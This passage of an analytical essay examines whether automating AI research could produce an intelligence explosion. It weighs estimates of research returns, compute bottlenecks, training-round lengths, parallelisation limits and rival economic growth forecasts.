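Ho and Whitfill acknowledge flaws in their estimates. Research in one field often helps another. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and this technique owes much to work on computer vision. Counting only papers on language misses that work, but counting all computer vision papers would include a lot of irrelevant research. Measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and chips also leaves out the academic research that the company draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

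The data on research output are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement in software quality, not a yearly series, so they had to assume that progress was steady. The arrival of reasoning models may well have sped it up.

Even the average rate is uncertain. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho puts software progress at about tenfold a year instead of threefold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho expects this to raise estimates of r several times over, but in the formula above it only about doubles r, to 2.0. The ends of the range give 0.6 and 3.4, so uncertainty about this input alone can move r from well below the threshold to far above it. This check is rough, because Ho's figure includes progress made after a model's main training and may not apply to the years the OpenAI data covers.

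Ho also describes a fault that makes r look too high, which is that some improvements help more as models get larger. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale. With 30 times more training compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Laboratories were increasing their computing power throughout the period, so the same invention gave them growing benefits, which appear in the data as new software progress. If computing power were fixed, that source of gains would disappear. After weighing both faults, Ho considers a software-driven intelligence explosion less likely than before, but does not rule it out.

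### The NanoGPT contest

In a July 2026 study, METR tried to measure the effort behind individual improvements in a public contest. Contestants competed to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR asked two leading contestants how long they had spent on six improvements, and had a language model estimate the hours behind each of the contest's records. From these, METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. That figure barely changed while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If doubling the speed does not increase the work needed for the next gain, β is close to zero, and almost any returns to extra effort would be enough for acceleration.

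METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, with good reason. The language model's estimates matched the contestants' own only loosely, and it tended to miss time spent on failed experiments. The contestants said that good ideas were running out, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. If so, better methods hid the fact that ideas were getting harder to find.

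The contest also shows how much r depends on which past research one counts. Each early gain of 1 per cent cost only about $200, because contestants could copy techniques that others had already developed. They had put in about $50,000 worth of work by the end of this phase. The total later rose fivefold to $250,000 while training became about 2.3 times faster, which implies an r of only about 0.5. But these totals leave out the research behind the copied techniques. If that research had cost, say, $500,000, adding it to both totals would raise r to about 2.7.

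### Would the returns stay the same with AI researchers?

All these estimates come from research that people mostly did themselves. To apply them to AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and computing power combine into a single quantity of effort, and that ideas get harder to find at the same rate whichever of the three supplies the effort.

METR's tests of AI agents on the NanoGPT contest give some reason to doubt that the returns would be high enough. METR gave each agent up to $10,000 for computing and model use. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, and their progress then slowed sharply. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer liked some of the ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". In the search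 model, this amounts to drawing many candidates from a small pool, and the returns to research effort, r, would be lower for a workforce that did this than for people.

Both models are now out of date, and the agents that solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026 evidently did more than adjust settings. Chan and colleagues also give a reason r might be higher with AI. Even a great many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, so a smarter system could be worth more than its efficiency gain suggests.

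Changes in method also affect the historical estimates. Chip designers acquired simulators and synthesis programs during the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, so the estimated r of about 5 includes whatever those tools contributed. With the tools of 1971, the same effort would have produced less progress. Automated researchers would therefore have to keep improving their methods just to match the returns that people achieved.

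We can't infer r from the present speed-up at Anthropic either, because we can estimate β only from how quickly the gain fades. In AI, the fading should be visible soon. Suppose software efficiency was tripling every year and a jump in effort doubled the pace, to ninefold a year. If effort then stayed constant and β were 1, the pace would fall back to its old level in five or six months. If β were 0.5, it would take about 11 months. But laboratories keep adding chips and better agents, which could hide the decline, so outsiders would need to know how fast total effort is growing as well as how fast the models are improving.

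## How far would computing power, waiting time and coordination slow the loop?

Even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, progress accelerates only if adding AI researchers gets more research done. The researchers need chips for their experiments, have to wait for the results, and have to divide the work without duplicating it. A simple count of researchers does not reflect these limits.

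### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI laboratories use most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews, and data in five.

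Better software would let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, but it would not increase the computing power available for their experiments. The researchers might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from each one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this can go using the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. This is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of computing to staff when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.

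Research effort, F, then follows the same kind of average that Benjamin Jones used for research tasks:

F = [γ · K^θ + (1−γ) · L^θ]^(1/θ), where θ = (σ−1)/σ

K is the computing power for experiments, L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and γ is the weight on computing. The value of σ determines what it takes for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips:

| σ | Condition for acceleration |
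|---|---|
| Above 1 (researchers can replace computing) | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ) · r is above 1 |
| Below 1 (each needs the other) | β is below zero |

If β were below zero, every discovery would make the next one easier, and a fixed number of people could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, so a σ below 1 would probably rule out an explosion driven by software alone.

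The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff, is 2.58. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to staff. With σ at 2.58, a laboratory buys about six times as much computing per employee when the relative price of computing halves, so chips would not hold back the loop.

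The other estimate assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so K is the number of experiments a laboratory can afford at close to full scale. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, because frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Laboratories still kept shifting their spending from staff to computing, as one would expect if staff could not replace experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

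Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies research used nine times as much computing as training. The two figures may define research differently, but with so much doubt about a single year, it is hard to trust a constant ratio over ten years. The baseline estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

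### What happens to r

Ho and Whitfill's correction to r uses the middle case, where σ is exactly 1. They estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research costs, so γ is about 0.67. If the number of researchers doubles while computing stays fixed, research effort is multiplied by the cube root of two, a rise of only 26 per cent.

This correction cuts r to a third. Their estimates from published papers fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and their estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing falls from 0.96 to 0.32. Progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips only if the uncorrected r were above 3, close to the top of their range for language models. Tadepalli's model produces an explosion in 49 per cent of simulations, but it leaves out limits on computing for experiments and training.

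But automation could still speed up progress a good deal, because laboratories keep buying chips. If computing for research grows at a steady rate g(K) and AI does all the work, software progress settles at

g(A) = r · g(K) / (1 − (1−γ) · r)

With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, software efficiency would improve about sixfold a year, up from threefold before automation. The pace would also jump temporarily when the AI researchers first arrived. Progress would then settle at a faster steady rate, the third rung of the ladder, but would not reach the fourth. AI researchers also compete with experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

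### Can small experiments predict large ones?

The case for a severe shortage of computing power assumes that experiments must grow with frontier models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that they may not have to. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments had been essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

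This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but some of the measured progress may have come from scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. A laboratory that tested ideas only on small models could therefore miss some of the most valuable ones. It would do better to test each idea on models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the method.

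In Whitfill and Wu's model, running experiments below full size changes whether progress accelerates only if AI researchers can keep learning from smaller and smaller fractions of that size. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. But if that fraction stays fixed, the experiments still grow in proportion to frontier models.

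Forethought also calculates the maximum speed-up from an unlimited number of AI researchers on today's chips, assuming that computing has half the weight in research. Its preferred range for θ is −0.2 to 0, and at −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times the present pace. The ceiling is very sensitive to the weight, and falls to about 8 times with Ho and Whitfill's value of two-thirds.

| θ | σ | Ceiling if γ = 1/2 | Ceiling if γ = 2/3 |
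|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Most estimates for the wider economy put θ between −1.2 and −0.15. Forethought doubts that they apply to AI research, partly because they are based on adding more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. It also thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given everything brilliant researchers could do to improve experiments. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. Overall, Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite limited computing at 10 to 40 per cent, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computing within a year on the same hardware.

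A laboratory could measure σ directly by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it could estimate σ more cheaply by using AI agents in place of staff, or by asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Three-month rounds

The equations for r treat progress as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, someone has to build and test a better system before it can do research. Ord calls the time needed to complete one loop the *generation time*. He shows that whether growth can become infinite depends more on this time than on the size of each improvement.

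If each round takes three months and doubles the efficiency of AI software, the four doublings in a year make a 16-fold gain. That is very fast but still exponential growth. If better systems also make bigger improvements, the first round might multiply efficiency by 2, the next by 3, then by 4 and so on. Efficiency would then grow 120-fold in the first year and 3,024-fold in the second. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only four rounds fit into a year and each one multiplies efficiency by a finite amount.

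Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds get shorter, and quickly enough:

| Length of successive rounds, in months | Gain per round | Gain after one year | Infinite by a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3… | 2 times | 16 times | No |
| 3, 3, 3, 3… | 2, 3, 4, 5… times | 120 times | No |
| 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75… | 2 times | About a billion times | No |
| 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375… | 2 times | Already infinite | Yes, after six months |

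In the third row, each round takes three months divided by the round's number. About 30 rounds fit into the first year and over 1,600 into the second, but the number of rounds completed by any date is finite. In the last row, each round takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of rounds fits into six months. Ord proves that even a fixed addition per round would then reach infinity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used the same reasoning in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, and the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so speed would become infinite after four years.

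Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. More plausibly, they would fall for a while and then reach a minimum. If each generation kept multiplying capability by the same factor, growth would speed up while generation times were falling, continue at a faster exponential rate once they stopped falling, and then level off as the technology approached its limits.

This does little to rule out an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, because years of progress can fit into months without anything becoming infinite. If software efficiency triples every year, it rises 27-fold in three years. To achieve that in six months with three-month rounds, each round would have to make software about 5.2 times as efficient, compared with about 1.3 times at the old pace. The rounds would have to bring much larger gains or get shorter.

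### Shortening a training run

The length of a round depends on what AI is improving. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades for a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips, months for the main phase of training, and seconds for the software that gives a model tools and instructions. The fastest loops probably have the least room for improvement, since a model that keeps rewriting that software still has the same abilities.

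Chan and colleagues report that frontier training runs can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another rough note, explains how a laboratory could shorten them. If training becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can train a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart one in half the time. The note's central guess is that software must double in efficiency about five times before software research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well would require a sixth doubling, so the acceleration would take only about 20 per cent longer.

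The delay is much greater if full automation arrives suddenly, before laboratories have begun to shorten their training runs. In a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day run, retraining lengthens the explosion from about five months to about 16. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the explosion's length. Forethought measures these times up to the point where capabilities become infinite, so both calculations assume that training runs can shrink without limit, which Ord doubts.

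Laboratories can also avoid retraining by improving a finished model or finding ways to run it more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. These methods would matter a great deal in a fast explosion, because the simulated explosion rarely finishes in under ten months if every generation needs a new training run and these runs initially take 100 days.

### How earlier fields shortened their rounds

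Most earlier research also had a minimum time per round, often one that money alone could not reduce.

| Round | Earlier | Later | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation of spring wheat | 12 months | About 2 months | A second growing site, then indoor lighting |
| A new inbred line of corn | 4 years or more | About 1 year | A way to double a single set of chromosomes |
| A new vaccine | 4 years at best | 11 months | Overlapping trials and early manufacturing |
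| An advanced chip's time in the factory | Several weeks | 3 months or more | More layers and processing steps |

Wheat breeders made the largest gain. In the 1940s Norman Borlaug's programme in Mexico began growing two generations a year by planting in the north in winter and in the central highlands in summer. Breeders who keep plants indoors under long hours of light can now grow up to six. Corn breeders used to self-pollinate plants for years to get a fully inbred line. They can now get one in about two generations by producing a plant with one set of chromosomes and then doubling that set. Field trials are now the slow step, because breeders still have to test new varieties outdoors over several seasons, but DNA tests let them reject many poor plants before planting them out.

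The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine. Companies overlapped the stages of testing and started production before they had the results. They also built on years of earlier research, which the 11 months don't include. They still had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease, which no amount of money could safely speed up.

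In chip factories, by contrast, each batch took longer to make because each new generation of chips needed more processing steps. Circuit simulators reduced the number of factory runs designers needed, but did not shorten each run.

None of these rounds got more than about six times shorter, and breeders needed decades to do that. AI laboratories should be able to shorten their rounds further, because a training run is a computation that better software can speed up directly. But they would still need a good substitute for the full-scale test, like the simulators chip designers used. A small experiment that reliably predicts how a large model will behave would save both time and computing power. Even then, progress might not be fast, since compilers improved slowly despite their short rounds.

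### How many researchers can work at once?

The idea production function allows for some duplicated work, but it sets no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. If λ is 0.5, a million times more researchers make progress a thousand times faster, and a hundred times more again make it another ten times faster. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that such unlimited gains are implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

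Trammell therefore adds a limit on *parallelisability*, which is how far researchers can divide the work. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work side by side. A good simulator of the factory would be one such technology, since engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is another. Three outcomes are possible after full automation:

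1. If the technology for dividing work improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual model holds and r determines whether progress accelerates.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates, only less quickly.
3. If it improves just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress, but the rate will not keep rising.

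In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. We can't tell from past data on r which outcome to expect. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work did. If so, there is little historical evidence of what happens when researchers suddenly become abundant.

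Automated researchers have some advantages over people in working together. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers a project can use. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may produce far fewer than a thousand different ideas. Trammell expects that laboratories will eventually be able to make their agents more varied than a human team, though today's agents are much less varied than one.

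The little evidence so far on whether very large teams of agents help is mixed. OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, so such teams can be useful on at least some problems. But nobody has reported how long 1,000 agents would have taken, so we can't tell how much the other 9,000 contributed. Mathematics also needs no experiments, so it may suit large teams better than AI research does.

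Trammell proposes an experiment that would supply the missing comparison. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, and the same fixed amount of time. They would look for the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way, then measure how much better coordination tools increase that size. The time needs to be fixed because ideas also get harder to find as a project goes on, and the resulting slowdown could be mistaken for a failure to divide the work.

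The researchers would also have to decide whether to give larger teams more chips. If every team had the same number, a shortage of computing could look like poor coordination. The best NanoGPT entries now train in under two minutes, so agents would also spend very little time waiting. A team that does well there could still stall on a frontier model, where even perfectly coordinated agents might wait months to learn whether their ideas worked.

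## Why do forecasts of the speed-up differ by decades?

Anyone who forecasts the speed-up must estimate limits like these, and the results depend heavily on the estimates. Two models published in 2026 both use a version of the idea production function, and both let machines take over research as well as ordinary work. In one, American growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the other, growth becomes infinite within six years once machines do all software research.

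### How much past growth came from automation

The slower forecast, from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), starts with the history of automation. The paper treats production as a long list of tasks and assumes that firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes them weak links, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

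In this model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity on the day it happens. A firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker barely does. Productivity growth is therefore

baseline + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital earned an average of 35 per cent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was −0.1 per cent at most, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. They point out that a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting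 matrices or writing essays than one in 1950.

They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Machines did about a third of tasks then and about four-fifths by 2023. In this scenario, machines keep getting better at the tasks they already did, but their output becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero. Further improvements in machines then hardly affect overall productivity, and at least 87 per cent of productivity growth disappears.

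Real computers show the same effect on a small scale. Their share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though firms now have vastly more computing power.

The 87 per cent figure is much less certain than the idea behind it. It falls to 57 per cent if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity fell. Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. When they presented the work in February, the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026)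 put automation's share of past growth at "around half".

The result also varies by industry. Freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced agriculture's productivity growth by only 28 per cent. That seems reasonable, because better seed raised output without replacing workers.

### Two futures from one model

For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. This raises income, part of which pays for more research. They use Bloom and colleagues' idea production function for the whole economy, with λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is only a third. The loop can still be strong because each 1 per cent increase in ideas makes machines several per cent better.

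The model's two runs differ mainly in how fast machines improve. The first uses the figure for private business, where machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second uses 9.5 points, on the assumption that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry.

| | If history continues | If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
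| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |
| Strength of the loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The number in the last row works like Yudkowsky's *k* for a nuclear reactor, in that growth explodes if it is above 1. At 0.95, growth instead approaches 19 per cent a year, but so slowly that hardly anyone alive today would notice. That long-run rate is also very uncertain, because by the paper's formula a strength of 0.90 would lead to 9 per cent and a strength of 1 to no limit. The forecast for 2075 is therefore much more robust than the forecast for the distant future.

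Both runs assume that the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. In the slow run, this 3 per cent limit makes no visible difference for 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti warn in the March 2026 draft that its numbers may change, and they have since revised the paper, most recently in November. Whichever version is used, slow change can still be large. In slides for a February talk, Jones predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

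### Research sectors that feed one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues divide research into sectors, each of which can make research in the others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, which improve the software. In a second feedback loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

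A simplified version with only software and chips shows how this can happen when neither sector could manage it alone. Let a be the share of a sector's research effort that AI supplies. The AI workforce grows with improvements in both software and chips, so on a fixed number of chips progress accelerates if

a(software) · r(software) + a(chips) · r(chips) > 1

Suppose r is 0.96 for software, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's staff and computing, and 5 for chips. If AI does all the software research and none of the chip research, the total is 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. If AI also does 5 per cent of the chip research, the total rises to 0.96 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.21, so a little automation in a field with high returns can be enough to cross the threshold.

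The result depends on AI researchers being able to run enough experiments. If computing power for experiments makes up two-thirds of the effort in software research, the combined strength of the loop drops to about 0.8, even though better chips also speed up the experiments.

The six-year simulation uses recent trends in AI progress and assumes 5 per cent automation outside software. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't overturn its result if machines take over tasks fast enough.

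Part of the gap between the two papers comes from their different starting points. The six-year forecast starts from fully automated software research. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up also starts from full automation. Jones and Tonetti start from today's economy, and most of their 40 years or so is spent automating the last weak links. The six-year forecast and the 2060 forecast would give the same date if software research became fully automated in the mid-2050s.

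### AI capability and national income

The forecasts are also of different things. Chan and colleagues ask how fast AI software would improve, while Jones and Tonetti ask how fast people would get richer.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, national income would rise by only about 1 per cent if everything software now does became free and unlimited. It would rise by less than a fifth if the same happened to all the work a person can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy.

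That second figure is too pessimistic as a forecast because it assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%. Neither figure includes the new ideas that so much free thinking would produce. The simulations are meant to estimate the faster growth those ideas might bring.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that economic growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. People at AI companies often expect far more. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year, and an Anthropic researcher who advises planning for "economic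 doublings" in the 2030s.

If Moll and Imas are right, national growth figures would be a poor early warning of an intelligence explosion. Economists will still be able to use them to test Jones and Tonetti's faster run quite soon, because growth in that run exceeds 6 per cent by 2030.

### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's data, private business has automated about 1.7 per cent of its remaining human tasks each year since 1950, and the computer industry about 4 per cent. At those rates, automating half of the remaining tasks would take about 41 years in private business and 17 years in the computer industry.

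By the same measure, Anthropic's figures for work that AI did with only high-level supervision imply a rate of about 70 per cent a year for AI research between March and August 2026, which would remove half of the remaining human work every year. The rate may fall if the easiest work was automated first. But because this rate is about forty times the other, forecasters who start from different ones will not agree on a date.

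The blog Bayesian Investor argued in July that Jones and Tonetti assume automation will happen too slowly. It forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario of the draft it was answering. It attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person, which it expects around 2030, whereas the slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. It also argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links.

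Jones and Tonetti largely agree with that last point, since growth in their model explodes only when the last weak links are gone. The dispute is over whether the last tasks will take longest to automate, as they have in the past. The blog argues that AI, unlike earlier machines, learns in a general way, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. The objection to the data is fair, but the date of 2030 rests on weaker evidence, mainly the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night, and success at programming is little evidence of when a robot could do either.

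Another reply, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), finds nothing in the model that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks alike, while real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. Its parameters come from 40 or more years of data and don't reflect the possibility that AI makes it easier to combine old ideas into new ones.

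Each of these changes would probably bring the explosion forward, but it's hard to say by how much, because the reply suggests extensions without building the better model, and concedes that suggesting them is far easier. Drug companies' neglect of disease models is a reason for caution about the first point.

### The past cases behind the assumptions

Most assumptions in these forecasts have at least one historical case that supports them, and nearly all of them have one that counts against them.

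| Assumption | Forecasts that rely on it | Past case in favour | Past case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income soon follows capability | Double-digit growth in the 2030s | Hybrid corn raised yields in the season farmers planted it | Factories waited about 40 years for large gains from electric motors |
| Machines take over the remaining tasks slowly | Jones and Tonetti's slow run | American business since 1950 | Iowa's farmers switched most of their corn to hybrids in five years |
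| Tasks are poor substitutes for one another | Both of Jones and Tonetti's runs | Early computers made calculation thousands of times cheaper, but research output at most doubled | AI algorithms kept improving although laboratories could afford fewer experiments near full scale |
| Research sectors strengthen one another | Davidson and colleagues | American toolmakers sold one industry's solutions to others | Computers have helped to design chips for half a century without an explosion |
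| Returns to research are high | Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion | Chip density, with an r of about 5 | Compilers, which made programs only about 4 per cent faster each year |
| Future growth will resemble recent growth | Jones and Tonetti's slow run | American growth of about 2 per cent a year for 150 years | The industrial revolution, when growth rose several-fold |

The third row matters less than the debate about it might suggest. Benjamin Jones's ceiling on the gains from partial automation also rises steeply as the last tasks are automated, so the elasticity mainly determines how long the wait feels before that point. The second row matters more, but its evidence is hard to compare because Iowa's farmers replaced one product with a better one, while the figure for American business is an average over thousands of kinds of work.

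The choice of period, in the last row, can affect a forecast more than anything else. Jones and Tonetti get a slow century when they use the history of private business, and infinite income when they use the history of one industry within it. Hanson goes back two million years and predicts a jump to growth at least 60 times faster. Davidson and colleagues use only the last few years of AI. Statistical tests can't settle which period to use, because that depends on which one AI belongs to.

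The computer industry is a doubtful guide to the whole economy because its machines improved so quickly largely through shrinking transistors, and hospitals and construction can't improve that way. It is also doubtful how well private business can predict the pace of AI research, since most of the machines businesses used had nothing to do with thinking.

### Institutions that change slowly

None of these models accounts for how slowly organisations can change. A hospital, for example, can take years to change its procedures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations adapt, even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had already grouped AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies,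 meaning powerful but not a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply that clinical trials will take years whatever AI does. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the second group should also ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing some drugs in simulation. The Covid-19 vaccines suggest that institutions can move much faster in an emergency.

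The argument is strongest for medicine and the wider economy. For AI research, Kapoor and colleagues rely on a different point, a "growing chasm" between tasks with a clear test of success and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. They give no dates, so their view is harder to prove wrong than a forecast for 2060. However, an agent-written paper that passed review would count against it.

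In a separate note about Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan says that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks does not necessarily lead to faster progress, let alone an explosion. He says that software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code release products somewhat faster, but that it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI.

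METR later estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, which suggests that progress has already sped up at one company. Narayanan also worries about an effect that would take longer to show up. If researchers all consult similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike, and a field could produce more papers but discover less.

### What AI researchers expect to stay slow

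Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what might hold up automated research. The outside limit they mentioned most often was computing power. But 15 also distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two said that an AI system can easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. One company researcher saw a model's ability to judge its own answers as the threshold for self-improvement, because human time would then stop being a constraint.

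The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. Progress since then fits the distinction quite well. Agents have become much better at well-defined research tasks, but outside mathematics, where a computer can check the result, they still have trouble telling which findings matter. If the researchers are right, the fast forecasts won't begin to apply until AI gets better at judging ideas.

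Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. We can't infer how common either view is from this sample, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get these 25 interviews and recruited some of them because they had written about the subject.

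The two groups also based their expectations on different histories. Company researchers described seeing one objection after another turn out to be wrong within a couple of years. Academics had in mind decades in which AI achieved little despite big promises, and some pointed out that companies that need to please investors have reasons to exaggerate.
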